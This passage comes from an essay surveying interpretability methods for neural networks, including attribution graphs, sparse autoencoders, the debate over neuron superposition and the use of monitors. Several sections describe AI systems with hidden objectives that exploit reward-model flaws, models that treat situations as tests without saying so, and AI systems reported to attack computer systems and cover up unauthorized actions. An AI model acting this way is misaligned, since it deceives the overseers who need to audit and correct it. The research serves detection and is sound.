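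The same example suggests the best reply to Coutanche. Common ancestry is one reason to carry a finding from one system to another, but experiments can provide another. The researchers discovered that the similarity was superficial without relying on common ancestry, and the same kind of experiment could have supported a deeper similarity. Researchers can also make a model more like the brain by training it further on recordings of brain activity. Even common ancestry doesn't guarantee that a finding will carry over, since two related species can keep the same trait while the molecules that produce it change.

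This reply succeeds, but it concedes much of Coutanche's point, because researchers can presume similarity when they study a fly but must test each comparison when they study a network. In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) doubts that language models would pass such tests. He assesses them at the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for explaining the brain. In his view, the claim that they can serve as model systems is plainly false for the physical implementation, poorly motivated for the algorithm, and problematic even for the task being solved. He does consider them good candidates as tools.

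Neither objection affects researchers who study a network to understand it or others like it. Someone who examines a small Olmo model to learn about a larger one can rely on the two models' similar architecture, data and training. These similarities reflect a kind of common history, and Ai2 has published the records. These researchers could drop the term "model organism" without changing their work.

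### What investigators can do to a network

People who study networks also have advantages that biologists can only envy.

| Kind of access | Trained network | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal structure | Every weight, exactly | Wiring maps of some brains, with much less known about how each connection behaves |
| Copies | As many identical ones as anyone wants | Even genetically identical animals develop differently |
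| Repeated development | Train again from the same starting weights, changing one condition | Nobody can raise the same mouse twice |
| Edits | Change one weight and later restore it exactly | Damage often spreads to neighboring tissue and may be permanent |

Because a trained network can be copied exactly, a researcher can ablate a part in one copy, leave another untouched, and give both the same input, so that any difference in the calculation comes from the ablation. This kind of comparison is harder with brains, because they differ between individuals and their activity varies randomly, and because healthy regions may take over the work of damaged ones. A network's weights don't change after an ablation unless somebody retrains it, although other parts may already be able to do the ablated part's job.

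Repeatable training is especially useful for finding out why a mechanism developed. Nanda and colleagues used it to test the role of weight decay. Researchers can also train thousands of small networks on one task and compare the solutions, as *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* points out. Large models are expensive to retrain, and few laboratories could repeat the whole Olmo 3 project to see the effect of one change in the data. Small rounding differences between machines can also prevent an exact repetition.

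All of this depends on having the model's weights. Companies keep the weights of many leading models secret, so an outsider studying one may have less access than a field biologist, who can at least capture an animal and examine it. Even full access doesn't guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of their chip, perfect copies of the chip and the power to alter any transistor. Their analysis still picked out "Donkey Kong transistors", which only that game needed to boot, without explaining how the chip worked. Such access mostly helps someone who already has a hypothesis, because they can test it quickly and exactly.

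People can also use precise edits to add designed parts to a trained network. Papailiopoulos (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Micromachines* that AI agents can write small modules directly as weights and attach them to a finished language model. One module is a calculator and another detects mistakes. The original model's behavior stays exactly the same until a module switches on. With modules attached and no further training, a small model's score rose from 41 to 55 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 13 to 35 percent on a test of following instructions.

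The resulting network is partly written and partly trained. Its calculator has a blueprint, so an engineer can check it against the rules of arithmetic, but nobody has a blueprint for the rest, including whatever the network does with the calculator's answer.

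## Choosing a method for a given question and checking its results

The question being asked is a better guide to method than how the system came about. Suppose a trained network is connected to a calculator program written by hand. An accountant needs a test to find out whether the system adds up invoices correctly, while its developer needs an experiment to find out why the network sometimes ignores the calculator.

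Most questions about trained networks are versions of the four in this table.

| Question | Method | A good answer | How a bad answer shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this system meet its requirement? | Tests on realistic cases, or a proof if there is an exact specification | Gives the requirement, the conditions and the error rate, with a margin | The system fails in use more often than the tests suggested |
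| Why does it behave this way? | Experiments that change one thing at a time, inside or outside the network | Predicts what a new change will do | The change has no effect, or a rival explanation predicts just as well |
| Will the next training run have a given property? | Several training runs, usually of smaller networks | A forecast with a range, written down beforehand | The finished network falls outside the range |
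| Does a finding hold for other networks? | The same measurement on networks that differ in size, design and data | Says which kinds of network it covers | Somebody tries another network and the finding disappears |

### Four questions about a tumor network

Suppose a hospital requires its tumor network to flag at least 90 percent of tumors. A network that flagged 90 out of 100 in the company's test may still miss that requirement, because with so small a sample, a standard calculation puts the true rate anywhere between about 83 and 94 percent. With 900 out of 1,000, the range would shrink to between about 88 and 92 percent. Rare failures are even harder to exclude. An agent that cheats in 1 percent of runs has about a one in 20 chance of completing 300 runs without cheating.

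Suppose the network flags far more patients from one of the hospital's buildings, and a technician suspects the cause is a small mark that the scanner there prints on each image. She can add the mark to healthy scans and erase it from others. If adding the mark leads to more flags and erasing it leads to fewer, her explanation has passed a test it could have failed. To learn how the mark changes the score, she would also have to change the network's internal activity.

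*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests that an explanation of a language model should, at minimum, predict the model's behavior better than someone could by just reading the prompt. Many plausible explanations would fail this test. For example, it isn't enough to predict that a model asked for a recipe will mention food, because anyone could guess that from the prompt.

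If the company plans to retrain the network on twice as many scans, the technician's explanation may not help much. Training will start again from random weights, and the new network could learn a different mechanism, as happened with networks trained on modular addition. The company needs to train several networks, because with only one it can't tell how much of an improvement came from the extra scans and how much from lucky starting weights.

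Finally, a researcher might want to claim that tumor networks in general rely on marks of this kind. Ten networks with the same architecture, trained on the same scans, would be weak evidence, because the architecture or the scans might be causing the reliance. The researcher should choose networks that differ in these respects, which is easy to neglect when one network has become the standard object of study.

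### Tracing one answer through a language model

The biological style of research is most impressive when it explains why a model gave a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They compare their tools to a microscope and their task to a biologist's, because a simple training procedure produces intricate mechanisms much as evolution's simple principles produce intricate organisms.

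Their method has four steps:

1. They train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the first. In place of neurons it has 30 million "features", units that are each active on only a few inputs and often stand for something people can name, such as Texas.
2. For one particular prompt, they add corrections wherever the replacement gets the original's activity wrong. They don't replace the attention mechanism but copy its behavior from the original.
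3. They trace which features strengthen or weaken which others, delete those that contribute little, and group the rest by meaning. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen the patterns that correspond to the features, and see whether its answers change as the diagram predicts.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The diagram suggests that it reaches this answer in two steps rather than by recalling a similar sentence it had memorized. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The diagram also includes a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two steps.

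When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it named things that aren't capitals. They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these while running the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This last result is strong evidence for the intermediate step. A model that had only memorized "Dallas, Austin" would not be expected to produce the capital of California when somebody changes an internal representation of the state. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

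Lindsey and colleagues check their diagram by intervening on the model, and they give most weight to changes in its final output, where the diagram's prediction can fail. To intervene, they hold the activity in earlier layers at chosen values. This guarantees that some of the effects in those layers will agree with the diagram, so that agreement is not evidence that the diagram is right.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. One well-tested example is enough to establish that the model can combine two facts internally. But a method that usually yields no clear picture can't show that the model never plans to deceive its users. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a failure to find a problem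 would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

Their work on poetry has the same limitation. The model had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the line, and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended the line with "habit". They found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or the tool had missed the plan.

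### Retraining the tool

A tool that is itself a trained network may give different results each time it is trained. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this with one of the most popular kinds, the sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list that it learns during training. The researchers trained it repeatedly on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers it started from.

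In one case, the tool extracted about 131,000 features from a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, but only about 30 percent of them appeared in both versions of the tool. The pattern held in several layers of three language models, though one older design of the tool was more stable. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

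The Dallas result doesn't depend on which features a retrained tool might have found, because Lindsey and colleagues changed the original model and got the answer they had predicted. Their replacement model is also a different tool from the same family, so the 30 percent figure doesn't apply to it directly. A claim such as "this model has a feature for flattery" is less certain, because another version of the tool might divide flattery among several features or merge it with politeness. Lindsey and colleagues caution that features, unlike cells, are not yet clearly defined.

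A researcher who finds an interesting feature should retrain the tool to see whether the feature reappears, then intervene on it in the original model. Another useful check is to run the tool on a copy of the model with random weights. If the features found there look just as meaningful, the apparent meaning of the original features isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

### A blind audit

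Researchers can also test their methods on a model with a hidden property that someone already knows, much as Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a processor that engineers understood. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to have a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on documents about invented flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had not been rewarded for exploiting.

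Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

This is good evidence that an investigation can find a planted objective, but it doesn't show that investigators need to look at the model's internal activity. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and searching the data alone can reveal a great deal if the data contains documents about the flaws. A developer auditing its own model also has the training data and should search it.

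Lindsey and colleagues traced the answers of a model with the same kind of hidden objective. Features representing the reward models' flaws were active in every conversation they examined, even when the flaws were irrelevant. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the diagram, features for recipes in general contributed most to this answer, and the path through the flaw features was weak. Even so, suppressing the flaw features changed the answer to "vegetables". Training had apparently produced a direct habit of recommending chocolate as well as the broader objective, and an explanation based only on the objective would have missed the habit.

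*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool, made by training two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a piece of internal activity in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is better. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, AI agents with this tool beat agents with other tools, and they could succeed even without access to the training data.

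The descriptions are easy to read, which is useful but also risky, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require a description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so in its answers.

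### A neuron for cats and cars

Researchers developed replacement models and sparse autoencoders largely because they came to believe that individual neurons were too confusing to study. Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of its neurons responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to have several unrelated functions. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, also described a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs.

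The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in the same neurons. For example, a network could represent three concepts as arrows of length 1 on a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart. It would store a concept as the position of its arrow's tip, which takes only two numbers. To read a concept back, it would measure how far the stored position lies in the direction of that concept's arrow.

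If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the positive readings still correspond to the right pair, though at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works well for concepts that seldom occur together, such as cats and car fronts in photographs. But each of the two stored numbers responds to more than one concept, so a researcher who looks at one of them sees an arbitrary mixture.

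In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people behind the original evidence, withdrew it. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread InceptionV1. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

The argument about the famous neuron is about the methods used to study it. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that researchers used to study a neuron by having a program generate an image that activated it as strongly as possible. The program took shortcuts and filled its images with whiskers and fur, because the training photographs included so many animals. Cammarata's team made the program stay closer to real photographs and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. The team now interprets it as a detector of V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame and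 the spray from a fireboat all activate it, and round objects such as balls and wheels suppress it.

The "dog" neurons turned out to detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. Information about cars passes through them to later neurons that separate cars from dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the supposed hidden combination, and that the circuit was the only one of its kind the team showed.

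Early researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones responded to broader categories. For example, a smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network would have several.

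Cammarata tried to force superposition by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons, each of these ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, each had a broader but coherent function, and one combined what had been ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against superposition in that layer. But the layer mostly detects curves and other simple shapes, which are easy to combine coherently, so the result might be different in a layer that detects objects such as cats and cars.

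### From images to language

The essay's claims about language models are bolder and rest more on judgment. In current models, a neuron's activity can be strongly positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

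Cammarata attributes many of the remaining oddities to "recursive generalization", in which the range of things a neuron responds to expands in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither string. This explanation is sensible if researchers can observe these steps during training, and Cammarata says they can. It is much less convincing if they see only the finished neuron, since an ingenious person can connect almost any two things in a few steps. A fair control would be to show the judges random mixtures of text and count how often they find a connection there too.

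*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, provides firmer measurements from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called "experts". When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activity in these experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that a neuron responds to from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

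Distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text is a fairly easy test. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activity word by word from its description. When the team switched off a neuron and substituted the simulation, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a substitution could at most have repaired. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim only that a neuron's important activity usually has a small number of functions.

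Like Goodfire, Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to neurons. Nine months before the essay, their paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that a language model's neurons describe its activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship program, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work mostly recorded which inputs make it active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts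 at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

This is the right measurement for finding a neuron's causal-role function. A neuron can respond to several things and still have one function, just as a fire alarm responds to smoke, steam and burnt toast but is there to warn of fire.

### Replies to the neuron essays

The objections to Cammarata are mostly about the scope of the results. According to 商傳媒's *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought its overall effect might be less significant than others had suggested. Nanda's reason was that approximating what every neuron does isn't the same as understanding how the whole network works.

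*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) quantifies this objection in 23 open models. It measures how many neurons each model has to keep for each token to limit the rise in error to 2.9 percent, the figure from the Goodfire paper. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons has a single clear job, nobody can explain the model's next word by reading 286,000 labels.

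The study also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out a group of neurons that is always active. With that group included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, not 7.8 percent. A different way of ranking the neurons lowers that to 12 percent, so the model still works without most of them.

Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may seem very selective partly because the router sends each expert tokens that are already alike. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by a simple statistical method and found that the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. Inneratom-ai hasn't checked the model that Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on what the token is, and hasn't yet tested the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job.

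testingthewaters objects that the results may depend on which texts the researchers used. People want interpretability mainly for unexpected behavior, and ordinary documents may not produce any. The post suggests trying nonsense, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and invented patterns that the model has to pick up on the spot. Nobody has to give up the neuron results to accept this. They just have to wait before relying on them in the cases that worry them most.

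Another possibility is that superposition may occur outside the neurons but not in them. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running set of numbers called the residual stream, which all later layers can read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to pack extra concepts into this stream, where the need for space is greater, but not into the neurons, where the packing would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata is correct about the neurons, and the arrows on the sheet of paper still describe how information travels between them.

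The old claim that most neurons can't be interpreted now looks wrong for image models, and probably for language models. The number of neurons with exactly one function is harder to determine because it depends on what counts as one function, as Cammarata admits.

### Facts about a design that looked like facts about networks

For about six years, many researchers accepted as fact that neurons in neural networks mix unrelated concepts. If Cammarata is right, that appearance was partly a result of human decisions. Engineers chose an architecture whose deep layers learned badly. Other people assembled a collection of photographs with far more dogs than cars, which drew the generated images toward dogs. Researchers then chose a way of generating images that exaggerated the problem.

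The word "grown" encourages the mistake of treating a trait of one well-studied network as a trait of networks in general, as if the network were a specimen of a species. InceptionV1 was a product of particular choices, and Cammarata could show that they mattered by changing some of them and training the network again.

The same caution applies to the new results. The 99 to 100 percent figure applies to InceptionV1 with certain improvements, and neurons in mixture-of-experts models may be selective partly because of the router. A future architecture could make neurons harder to interpret again. To draw conclusions about networks in general, researchers need to vary the design deliberately, and until they do, they should name the design along with the finding.

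### Training for simpler internals

Design choices can make a network hard to understand, so engineers can try to make choices that make it easier to understand. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) did this with very small networks in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Training can often reach the same low error with different weights, as in the two-weight example with many equally good answers. Jermyn and colleagues steered training toward solutions in which each neuron responds to one concept, without increasing the error.

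"Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models" found that networks in which most neurons respond to a single feature tend to have moderately negative biases. A bias is a fixed number added to a neuron's sum, and a negative one keeps the neuron inactive unless its inputs match strongly. The paper used this finding to produce networks in which most neurons responded to one feature, and it also explained the neurons that didn't. Toy models are far simpler than a chatbot, but the result shows that a simpler internal structure doesn't always reduce accuracy.

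In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a more drastic approach. They trained small transformer language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In one task, the model has to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could follow the whole mechanism. An early layer detects the quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies this information to the place where the text ends. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

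Such models need much more computing power to reach a given level of ability, and Gao and colleagues didn't know how to make them large without losing their simplicity. A company is unlikely to accept these drawbacks in its main product. Cammarata's result is more encouraging because engineers had introduced the changes to InceptionV1 to improve learning, and the clearer neurons were a side effect.

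A network trained for simplicity can score well on a measure of simplicity without becoming easier to understand, just as the CoastRunners boat collected points without finishing the race. Developers therefore need to check it as they would any other network, by testing whether people can use an explanation of it to predict what a change will do.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain a neural network completely by breaking it into parts and describing how they work together. Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that over the past year the team had moved toward research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying how models think at levels of description other than their smallest parts.

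One reason is that the other ways of monitoring a model are getting less reliable. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but more capable models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. If problems with a model no longer show up in its written reasoning, developers have to look for them in its internal activity.

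Another reason is that developers now have real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigating these cases often requires knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted, and the people affected can't wait for a complete theory of neural networks. Anthropic also wants to predict how a planned training run will affect a model's behavior.

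The remaining reasons concern what has worked. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now bases monitors for deployed models on tools that do this.

Google DeepMind's team had come to a similar view a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, including Nanda, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. Two leading teams have lowered their hopes for complete explanations, while Goodfire has raised its own. Their disagreement may be smaller than it seems, since a neuron with one clear job helps someone build a monitor even if nobody ever explains the whole network.

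Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons according to what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behavior in fine-tuned models. In another test, Shone and Dunlap looked at methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tried seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who tested only the model's answers might wrongly conclude that it was gone.

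A monitor is easier to judge than an explanation because its developers can plant bad behavior in a model, then count how often the monitor catches it and how often it raises a false alarm. A hospital counts the same things when it tests a network that detects tumors. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider its monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
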